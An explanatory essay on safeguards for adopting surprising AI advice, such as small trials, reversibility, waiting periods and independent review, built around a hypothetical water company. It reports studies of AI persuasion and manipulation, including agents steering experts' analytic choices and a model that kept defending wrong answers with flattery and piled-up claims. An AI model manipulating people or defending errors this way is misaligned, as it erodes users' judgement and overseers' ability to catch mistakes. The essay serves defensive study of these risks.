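# Graduated and reversible adoption of surprising AI recommendations

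## What the problem is and which safeguards answer it

Graduated and reversible adoption is a way of acting on unexpected advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) when the people who receive it cannot settle by reasoning alone whether it is right. They try the advice on a small scale first, keep the means to undo it, and set in advance who may decide and how soon. Such procedures have a long history in medicine, where doctors try new drugs on a few patients before giving them to many. Using these procedures to protect against a persuasive argument is newer.

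A hypothetical water company runs 60 treatment works and adds chlorine at each to kill bacteria and viruses. An AI system studies the works' records and suggests improvements, most of them routine, such as replacing a pump or cleaning a filter earlier. Then it recommends cutting the chlorine dose by a third at all 60 works. This surprises the engineers, who would have kept the dose the same or reduced it slightly at a few works.

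According to the system, much of the present chlorine dose is surplus, because the company set its doses before it improved its filters and cleaner water uses up less chlorine. In its account, the surplus also spoils the taste and reacts with plant matter in the water to form unwanted by-products. The engineers spend a week checking the chemistry and the calculations, put their objections to the system, get good answers and find no flaw. If the argument is right, customers get better water for less money, but if it is wrong, bacteria may survive in the pipes of every town the company serves, all in the same week.

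The AI system in this story is the *adviser*, which makes the recommendation and argues for it. A *hearer* is a person who reads or discusses the adviser's full argument, so the engineers are hearers. A *decider* is a person with authority to put the recommendation into effect, here the operations director. One person can be both a hearer and a decider. A *surprising recommendation* is advice that departs from what competent people in the field would have done without it, so the chlorine advice stays surprising even after every engineer agrees with it.

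### Refusing everything, accepting everything

The company could refuse surprising advice. Its water would stay as safe as it is today, but the company would lose most of the value of a capable adviser, because it would be paying for recommendations that only matched what its engineers already intended to do.

Refusing to act on a convincing argument can be reasonable. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and finding him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, whose theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be false. Alexander concluded that in ancient history he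 should stop weighing arguments and take the professors' word. He also admits that only people who never learn this kind of refusal can discover that something basic is wrong.

The water company cannot use his solution. Surprising recommendations depart from what the professors would say, so if the company always sided with the professors, it would refuse every one of them.

The opposite policy is to act on any argument that nobody can refute. This gives control over the chlorine to whoever argues best, even if they don't know the most about water. In this company, the adviser argues best, so control goes to the adviser and to anyone who can influence it, such as a supplier or an intruder.

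The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the two errors blind deference and irrational scepticism. He takes seriously the view that a sufficiently reliable AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it is the track record: if the system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement makes you wrong more often. Lange rejects the view, partly because users tend to assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know, and partly because such systems do not hesitate or show doubt in the way a struggling human expert does. On his alternative, the AI's output counts as one weighty reason among the user's own. The user normally defers, and holds back in four situations:

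- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The first and last of these could well apply to the chlorine. Nobody has run the works at this dose, so nobody has validated the adviser there. An engineer may remember an old main where water stands for days, but she has to remember it while talking to a system that is very good at answering objections. Lange's test also concerns what to believe, which does not settle how many works to change. A director who thinks the adviser is 90% likely to be right must still choose between changing one works on Monday and changing 60.

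### Persuasion and manipulation

Part of the difficulty would disappear if people could tell an honest argument from a manipulative one. The difference is fairly clear in theory. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines rational persuasion by an AI as output likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade their decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses that scrutiny.

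Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each fits some ordinary cases poorly. Nagging is done openly and involves no trick, yet most people would call it manipulative. Graphic pictures of smoking's damage to the lungs work partly through emotion, but few people object to them.

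For the water company, the trickery account matters most. One of its proponents, Claudia Mills, describes the manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knowing that they are bad. Two advisers could produce identical documents for different reasons. One has made an honest mistake about the filters. The other has data showing that the filters are failing, but leaves it out because its developers rewarded it for cutting costs. Only the second could be manipulating anyone. The engineers can't tell the two cases apart from the document alone, because neither the adviser's aim nor the missing data appears in it.

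Real arguments can also mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session, and they call the distinction "hard to sustain in practice". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

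Experiments give little reason to rely on users' vigilance. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that had been instructed to push titles the researchers had picked at random. Only 22.3% reported noticing any bias, and the figure fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was also told to hide its aim. Those who did notice were mostly right about which books it was pushing. Warning people beforehand and labelling the promoted books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce how often people chose those books.

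Noticing an AI's persuasion may not be enough to resist it either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants clearly detected that an AI was tailoring its case to their circumstances, but their rankings of the options still moved toward the AI's. A company also cannot rely on counting manipulative cues in a text. Akbulut and colleagues found in nine studies with 10,101 people that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing beliefs or behaviour.

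Choosing an e-book is very different from setting a chlorine dose. Engineers with a week to decide should do better than shoppers, but these studies cannot show how much better.

Even a perfect manipulation detector would let some harmful advice through. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that wholly rational persuasion can end in harm when somebody lacks a fact. For example, good reasons may persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to. Similarly, the adviser may reason soundly from company records that omit the old main. The detector would be right to let that argument through, because the argument isn't manipulative.

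### Where the worry came from

The idea that an argument can be a security risk developed on internet forums about AI safety. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, set out a version of it in 2018. Image-recognition systems do well on ordinary pictures but fail badly on pictures designed to fool them. Dai suggested that human values and judgement may likewise be sensible in a small range of situations and unreliable outside it. If so, an AI sincerely trying to help could stumble on moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

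Dai thought deliberate attacks would be easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target has come to believe a claim, and can train a system on the result. A defender has to teach a system to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define that difference. One reader objected that people can reason slowly and explicitly, which should help them notice when a quick reaction is wrong. Dai agreed that slow reasoning and quick reactions check each other. But both can err in the same direction, and a check that works against human persuaders might fail against a much stronger search for arguments.

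Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, discussed this theme in a 2020 essay, which he labelled speculation, on persuasion tools, meaning systems that select or write persuasive messages, or coach people in persuasion. He opened with another blogger's suggestion that taking arguments at face value might already be a vulnerability. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, but thought even a modest decline in collective judgement would matter because it would make every other problem harder to notice.

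### Limiting what an argument can cause

The safeguards that address this worry let the engineers read everything the adviser produces, argue with it and be convinced by it. They limit what the engineers can then do with the dosing pumps. Nobody has to work out whether the adviser's argument is honest, mistaken or manipulative, because a wrong dose does the same damage in each case.

A *small trial* means acting on the recommendation at limited scale, with the measurements chosen and a *stopping rule* written down beforehand. The stopping rule is a condition that ends the trial or allows the next step. The company lowers the dose at one works and tests the water for bacteria. This can catch both honest errors and misleading arguments, because the bacteria count doesn't depend on how persuasive the recommendation was. It may miss harm that develops slowly.

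Keeping a way back means making the change *reversible*, so that people still have the means to undo it at a known cost and within a known time. For the company, that involves keeping chlorine in stock and retaining staff who know the old settings. This safeguard reduces the harm from an error once something else has revealed it, but doesn't help detect the error.

A *waiting period*, or cooling-off period, is a fixed delay between hearing an argument and being allowed to act on it. It is meant mainly to guard against momentary enthusiasm, but it also gives people time to remember an objection they had forgotten. It does little against a wrong argument that is just as convincing two weeks later.

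*Independent review* is review by people whose errors have different causes from the first reviewer's. Three engineers who have all read the adviser's document may make a *shared error*, a mistake that all reviewers make for the same reason. A microbiologist who sees only the raw measurements is better able to catch an honest mistake or a flawed argument that persuades engineers.

The company can also separate the people who hear the AI's argument from the person who decides. The engineers study the full argument and give the director a plain statement of the proposal, the evidence and the possible harm. A misleading argument that persuades through its presentation loses much of its force when summarized this way, but a subtle, correct argument may too.

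The company needs to set all this up before the adviser makes its argument, because engineers who are already convinced will see it only as a delay, and often they will be right. If the adviser's chemistry is sound, each month of trials is another month in which customers drink the by-products. The company can't put every pump replacement through the whole procedure, so it also needs a rule for deciding which recommendations must be adopted slowly.

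### High-reliability organizations

Some workplaces have faced a related problem for decades. A *high-reliability organization* runs dangerous operations, such as a nuclear plant or an air traffic service, with very few accidents. The idea gained ground around 1990 in response to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who doubted that anyone could run complex and hazardous technology safely. Other researchers pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had done so for long periods. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a US government primer on patient safety, describes a carrier where planes take off or land every 48 to 60 seconds and everyone on board has both the authority and the duty to make adjustments that keep the operation safe.

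Two researchers at the University of Michigan, Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, reduce the habits of such organizations to five principles:

1. *Preoccupation with failure.* People report errors and study small lapses, and they distrust a long run of success because it breeds overconfidence. They treat a near miss as a warning.
2. *Reluctance to simplify.* They look for evidence against their first explanation and ask people with different backgrounds. "The filters are better now" would be the start of an inquiry.
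3. *Sensitivity to operations.* They watch what is happening minute by minute, at the pumps and taps, and keep revising their picture of it.
4. *Commitment to resilience.* They assume that something will go wrong and build up spare skills and capacity, so that they can contain the trouble and recover quickly.
5. *Deference to expertise.* In a crisis, the lead passes to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, whatever their rank.

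Weick and Sutcliffe also warn against managers acting on a first impression and then looking only for evidence that supports what they have done, a pattern that closely fits the water company.

There is little direct evidence that the principles improve safety. PSNet notes that few studies report their effect on patients. One Canadian health system recorded fewer falls, pressure injuries and infections a year after adopting a high-reliability strategy, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

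When the adviser is an AI, the fifth principle requires care about what "expertise" means. PSNet's wording refers to the people closest to the work. At the water company, those are the operators at the 60 works, who may never have read the argument but know which pipes give trouble in August. If expertise meant having the best answer to every question, the principle would give the AI control of the chlorine.

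## How far AI advice moves people, and why a convincing case proves little

The engineers at the water company are experts, so they should be hard to talk into a mistake. On 27 October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic published *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls*, which reports an experiment on people in much the same position. Professional analysts did a realistic piece of work with an AI agent, and a coin flip determined what the agent would argue for.

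### Fifty analysts and a coin

The Romanian news agency Mediafax describes the study's set-up in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without an agent. Each analyst received data on a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme and had to recommend whether to expand or end it.

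The analysts chose how to measure productivity, which comparison to use, whether to count all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme, and how to weight the data. Each of these four choices had two reasonable options. *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, gives the options for productivity as harvest per hectare and harvest per unit of cost. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss decided which option the agent had to argue for. The agent had to do so without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against that option.

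Analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, when they would have picked it about half the time without its influence. The rate was 92% for the choice of productivity measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison and 81% for which farms to count, according to *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* from the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The coin put the agent on each side about equally often, so these analysts ended up choosing its option about 77% of the time. Analysts with no stated preference must have followed it even more often, since the overall average was 86%. This fits an explanation that Obozrevatel attributes to the researchers, which is that experts often form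 their view during the work, and if the agent argues for only one option, they may adopt its assumptions without thinking much about the alternative.

Few analysts seem to have noticed the agent's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% reused at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) felt the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced the other analysts.

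The agent influenced analysts' final recommendations less than it influenced their choices of method. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The researchers link this smaller effect to the task's fixed threshold, a productivity gain of 3–4%, which the analysts could compare with the figure they had calculated. Setting a threshold beforehand may limit how far an argument can move people, but the researchers didn't compare analysts who had a threshold with analysts who had none. The agent could also have shifted the calculated figure through the four earlier choices.

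Even the smaller effect is uncertain. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on the overall recommendation had a p-value of 0.037 in a simple analysis and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the agents had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Both tests looked for an effect in only one direction, and the more common two-directional test would roughly double both values.

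The experiment also covered only one task, with 50 people, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents stronger preferences than they might have in ordinary work. Using an agent may have helped the analysts. Those with one finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those without, and 3 of 50 made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of 11. But the analysts who worked alone had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference.

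TecnoAndroid also points out that following a sound argument for a reasonable option doesn't mean giving up one's independence. That is fair to each analyst, and none of them need have done anything foolish. But the cooperative would have paid for expert judgement and received advice that was well argued but largely decided by four coin flips, which carry no information about farming.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

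In a much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

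The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world champion debaters, and the researchers gave the better ones money and time to prepare. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
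| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the human persuaders did better than the AI average. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again months later.

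The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

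In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

### Pushing back and noticing

The water company's engineers put their objections to the adviser and got good answers, but a study of management consultants suggests that they should not be too reassured. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the study, in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when the consultants questioned the model's answers.

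The model mostly defended its first conclusion, in three stages:

1. It added statistics and other information in support of its answer.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised more effort, but kept the same conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it combined more kinds of appeal, with claims about its credibility, further logical argument and friendlier language.

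The model did this even when it was wrong. *Validating LLM Output?*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the same researchers, adds in its abstract that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own expert judgement. Accounts differ on the study's size, with Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, giving 244 consultants. Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of how one model behaved under questioning than of how well its tactics worked. Newer models may behave differently.

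Still, it changes what the engineers can conclude from their week of questions. A human colleague with a weak case tends to run out of answers, so people learn to treat fluent answers as a sign of a strong case. If an AI answers just as fluently when it is wrong, its fluency is much weaker evidence that it is right.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* found that noticing an AI is tailoring its case doesn't protect people much either. The 240 participants, all with some investing experience, ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that people could reasonably rank in any order, and they assigned the AI's ranking without regard to the participant's. When the AI tied its points to the person's work, household and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without the tailoring.

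People who received the tailored arguments felt that the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A company that surveyed its staff about their trust in the AI could therefore miss its influence. These are group averages, so they can't show that each person who was persuaded had noticed the tailoring. The participants also had no savings at stake.

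### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can say that most of this evidence comes from people with little to lose. Participants gave opinions on policies, ranked imaginary investments or gave away part of a £1 bonus. They might be far more careful with a decision that could poison a town.

Evidence of large effects outside experiments is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes in a text conversation with a persuader, and that firm opinions and limited attention have long made it hard to change minds on a large scale. Their persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a trusted friend or doctor might do better against an AI.

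These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will soon swing elections. They apply less to the water company, which pays its engineers to spend whole days reading the adviser's work. The adviser doesn't have to compete for their attention, and it may even become the trusted colleague.

The point about high-stakes decisions is harder to answer because none of these experiments tested experts whose mistakes could cause serious harm. Modest stakes don't seem to help much. TecnoAndroid describes research from July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, who gave 3,132 people hard questions along with deliberately wrong hints from an AI. Participants could always answer "I don't know", but they gave that answer much less often when they had the hints. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for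 right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

The company needs to know how much more likely the chlorine advice is to be right given that its engineers find the argument convincing, rather than how persuasive AI is in general.

### What a convincing case is worth

Suppose a surprising recommendation has a 20% chance of being right before anyone hears the argument for it, which is a plausible starting point. Suppose also that the adviser can make a convincing case for 95% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. "Convincing" means the engineers have checked the argument and found no flaw.

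Out of 1,000 such recommendations, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The engineers find 190 of the right ones and 640 of the wrong ones convincing. After a week of study, then, a recommendation they find convincing has about a 23% chance of being right (190 out of 830), up from 20% before.

The general method is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

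odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 95/80, or about 1.19. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 1.19 gives odds of about 0.30, or a 23% chance. The increase is also small from a higher starting chance. If the advice had a 60% chance of being right, the same convincing case would raise it only to 64%.

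Now suppose that the adviser can make a convincing case for only 20% of its wrong recommendations. The engineers would then find 190 right and 160 wrong recommendations convincing, so the chance that a convincing recommendation is right would rise to about 54%. The likelihood ratio is 4.75. An adviser that can rarely defend its mistakes is therefore much more useful to listen to. If developers make it better at arguing for everything, its arguments become weaker evidence, even though each one sounds better. If it can argue equally well for anything, a convincing argument provides no evidence that the recommendation is right.

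An unconvincing case is stronger evidence than a convincing one. If the adviser that can defend 80% of its wrong recommendations fails to convince, the chance that its recommendation is right falls from 20% to about 6%, because such an adviser rarely fails to convince when it is right. Listening to the argument is still worthwhile, mostly for rejecting bad advice.

A small trial can provide much stronger evidence. If 90% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones pass it, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a pass raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 23% to about 73%.

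| Out of 1,000 surprising recommendations | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The engineers find the case convincing | 190 | 640 | 23% |
| The recommendation also passes a trial | 171 | 64 | 73% |

This calculation assumes that the adviser's skill in arguing doesn't affect the trial, and that the trial is good at catching bad advice. If the trial ended too early to reveal slow harm, and half of all wrong recommendations passed, a pass would raise the chance that the recommendation is right to only about 35%. Even at 73%, more than a quarter of recommendations that pass are wrong, so one successful trial wouldn't justify changing the dose at all 60 works at once.

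All these percentages are invented, and the real ones will vary with the adviser and the subject. The company could estimate them by taking old engineering questions whose answers it now knows, having the adviser argue for the right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others, and counting how often engineers who don't know the answers are convinced. This is close to Anthropic's experiment, except that one of the options would be wrong.

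### When experts can check the argument

An engineer may object that her judgment is better than this calculation implies, because she checks the chemistry as well as asking herself whether she feels convinced. The objection is serious, and whether it holds depends on how many wrong recommendations her checks expose. If they exposed all of them, the 80% in the calculation would fall to zero, and a case that passed her checks would be proof.

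An adviser's persuasiveness makes little or no difference when the conclusion follows entirely from steps that people can verify without the adviser's help. If the adviser says that a new pump will use less electricity, an engineer can calculate the saving from the manufacturer's figures and then read the meter. A mathematician can have a computer check every line of a proof.

Experts can also catch a mistake when they know what a sound argument must include. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, studied one common mistake in AI-written analysis. They asked 11 AI models to write code that predicts, for example, which children are at risk if social workers do not step in. In past cases, social workers did step in for many children, which improved their outcomes. A program that learns from all the records can therefore classify a child who needed help, and got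 it, as safe. Under suitable conditions, one simple remedy is to use only the records of children who received no intervention.

Without specific guidance, the models often failed to account for the effect of past decisions on the outcomes. The five newest models accounted for it in only 23% of their child-welfare answers. In 57%, the written explanation mentioned the effect but the code didn't correct for it, so someone who read only the explanation could easily think the problem had been handled. An analyst who knew about the problem could find it by checking which records the code used. When the researchers specified the target, the assumption behind it and the method, the models got it right 99–100% of the time.

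The water company's records have the same problem. They show very few bacteria in the pipes, but they come from years when every works used the full dose of chlorine. An adviser that learned from them could conclude that the water is clean enough to need less chlorine, when the chlorine is what keeps it clean. An engineer who thinks of this can ask which records come from periods of low dosing. If there are none, further argument can't make up for the missing data.

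Checking works less well when a conclusion depends on judgement. Anthropic's analysts were experts in this kind of work, but they could not choose between two reasonable options by checking for errors. Four choices with two options each allow 16 different defensible analyses. If those analyses give different answers, an adviser aiming for a particular answer can steer people towards an analysis that produces it, and an expert who checks every line will find nothing wrong.

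Experts also cannot rely on a feeling of independence. An essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter mentions a colleague who did not feel "beholden" to an AI's comments. The writer doubts that anyone can be so sure, but admits to using the same test of whether the AI's influence can be felt. In Anthropic's experiment, the analysts who thought of the recommendation as mainly their own would have passed that test.

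The engineers can recalculate how quickly chlorine breaks down in cleaner water and compare the adviser's figures for the new filters with their own measurements. But they cannot calculate what will grow in the old main at a dose nobody has tried.

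## Deciding which recommendations must go slowly

Testing a lower dose in the old main would take months, and if the adviser sends 300 recommendations a year, the company can't run a trial for each one. It has to sort them quickly, in a way that works even when the people sorting have just heard an excellent argument.

### Four questions

A member of staff can sort each recommendation by answering four questions in writing before anyone acts on it.

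1. *How surprising is the advice?* A good argument makes its conclusion seem obvious, so the engineers should record what they would do before they consult the adviser. Here they would have written "no change, or a cut of up to 5% at a few works". A cut of a third at all 60 works is far outside that range.
2. *How bad is the worst outcome?* The member of staff assumes that the advice is wrong and describes what would follow, however unlikely that seems. Scale matters, since the same wrong dose does far more harm at 60 works than at one.
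3. *Can people undo it?* The answer has to cover the effects as well as the action. An operator can restore the old dose within an hour, but nobody can take back an infection.
4. *Can people check the claim directly?* A direct check is one whose result doesn't depend on how well the adviser argues, such as reading a meter.

| Recommendation | Surprising? | Worst outcome | Can people undo it? | Direct check? | Route |
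|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a worn pump early | No | A wasted pump | Mostly | Inspect the pump | Ordinary approval |
| Move to an unusual electricity tariff | Yes | Higher bills | At the next renewal | Recalculate last year's bills | Act once the figures agree |
| Read customers' meters half as often | Yes | Wrong bills | Yes, with refunds | No | Start now, look again in three months |
| Cut chlorine by a third at all 60 works | Yes | Illness in many towns | The dose, but not the illness | No | Slowly |

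The company adopts surprising advice slowly when the worst outcome would be severe and permanent and the claim behind the advice can't be checked directly. If the claim can be checked, the company runs the check and acts on the result. If surprising advice could do only mild or reversible harm, the company adopts it and sets a date to review it. Unsurprising advice goes through the usual approval.

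### How nuclear plants sort changes

American nuclear plants use a similar procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a rule that engineers know by its number, 10 CFR 50.59, each plant's operator compares a proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report. This report describes the equipment and procedures, and analyses what would happen in various accidents. The operator may go ahead without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. It needs approval first if the change would:

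- more than minimally increase the frequency or the consequences of an accident in the report;
- more than minimally increase the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety;
- make a new type of accident possible;
- make it possible for safety equipment to malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
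- depart from the method of evaluation that the report used.

An operator that decides a change needs no approval must write down why and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

None of the criteria concerns the benefits of the change, so the money a modification might save has no bearing on whether the operator needs approval. This helps protect against a persuasive adviser, because much of the case for less chlorine is about taste, by-products and money. Under a similar rule, the engineers would set those benefits aside and ask whether a lower dose could make an outbreak more likely, which it obviously could.

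The criterion about methods is also relevant, because the adviser argues that the company set its current doses using an outdated calculation. That may be true, but an adviser that can replace the calculation can also make an unsafe dose look safe, so someone should approve the new calculation separately.

The rule has a weakness that the company would share. The plant's operator itself decides whether a change meets the criteria (NRC, 1997). An operator that badly wants a change may persuade itself that the increase in risk is minimal, and inspectors may not read its reasons until long after the work is finished.

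In July 2026 the NRC proposed loosening the rule. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators could use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change some methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for validating them. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

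Numbers may well be better than an engineer's impression of what counts as minimal. But a water company that copied these changes would let its adviser influence the sorting in two new ways, by supplying the risk figure and the method behind it. The company would need someone else to validate the method before the recommendation arrived.

### One-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argued that how quickly people make a decision should depend mostly on whether they can undo it. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, which Retail Week reprinted, he called consequential decisions that are irreversible or nearly so "one-way doors" and said people should make them slowly, with much consultation. He said most decisions are reversible "two-way doors", which individuals or small groups with good judgement should make quickly. He worried that large organizations use the slow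 process for both, which makes them timid and less inventive. In a footnote he admitted some survivorship bias, since companies that habitually make irreversible decisions quickly fail before they grow large.

A year later, in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he added that people should make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like. Waiting for 90% is usually too slow, and mistakes may do less harm than expected if you are good at correcting them.

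This is sensible advice about the electricity tariff, but people can easily mistake a one-way door for a two-way door, as the chlorine cut shows. An engineer might call the cut a two-way door because turning a dial back is simple. A later Amazon shareholder letter defines a two-way decision more carefully, as one that people can reverse with "few (if any) ramifications". By that definition the chlorine cut is a one-way door, because people may fall ill before anyone turns the dial back.

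Bezos's enthusiasm for bold bets also depends on the kind of business he was in. He wrote that anyone offered a 10% chance of a hundredfold payoff should take the bet every time. A failed shopping website loses the money investors put into it, while a successful one can earn many times more. The water company can gain at most slightly better and cheaper water, but its possible loss is much larger.

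### When a direct check replaces delay

Some very surprising claims can be accepted without waiting. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

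The checkers first used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several separate programs then checked the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, and that the checkers used an inert copy of the file in case the original contained malicious code.

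The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the argument. Mathematicians can still rely on the result today without anyone having had to find the argument convincing.

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

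Only about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend, who thought the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have used the verified theorems immediately and waited to use the others until someone had checked them.

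A direct check settles only the exact claim it tests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine the whole numbers and then seem to prove Fermat's Last Theorem without proving it. If a theorem isn't already stated in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the code expresses the mathematical claim.

The written argument may also differ from the one the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to turn this proof into Lean, it used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the computer verified a correct proof of the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

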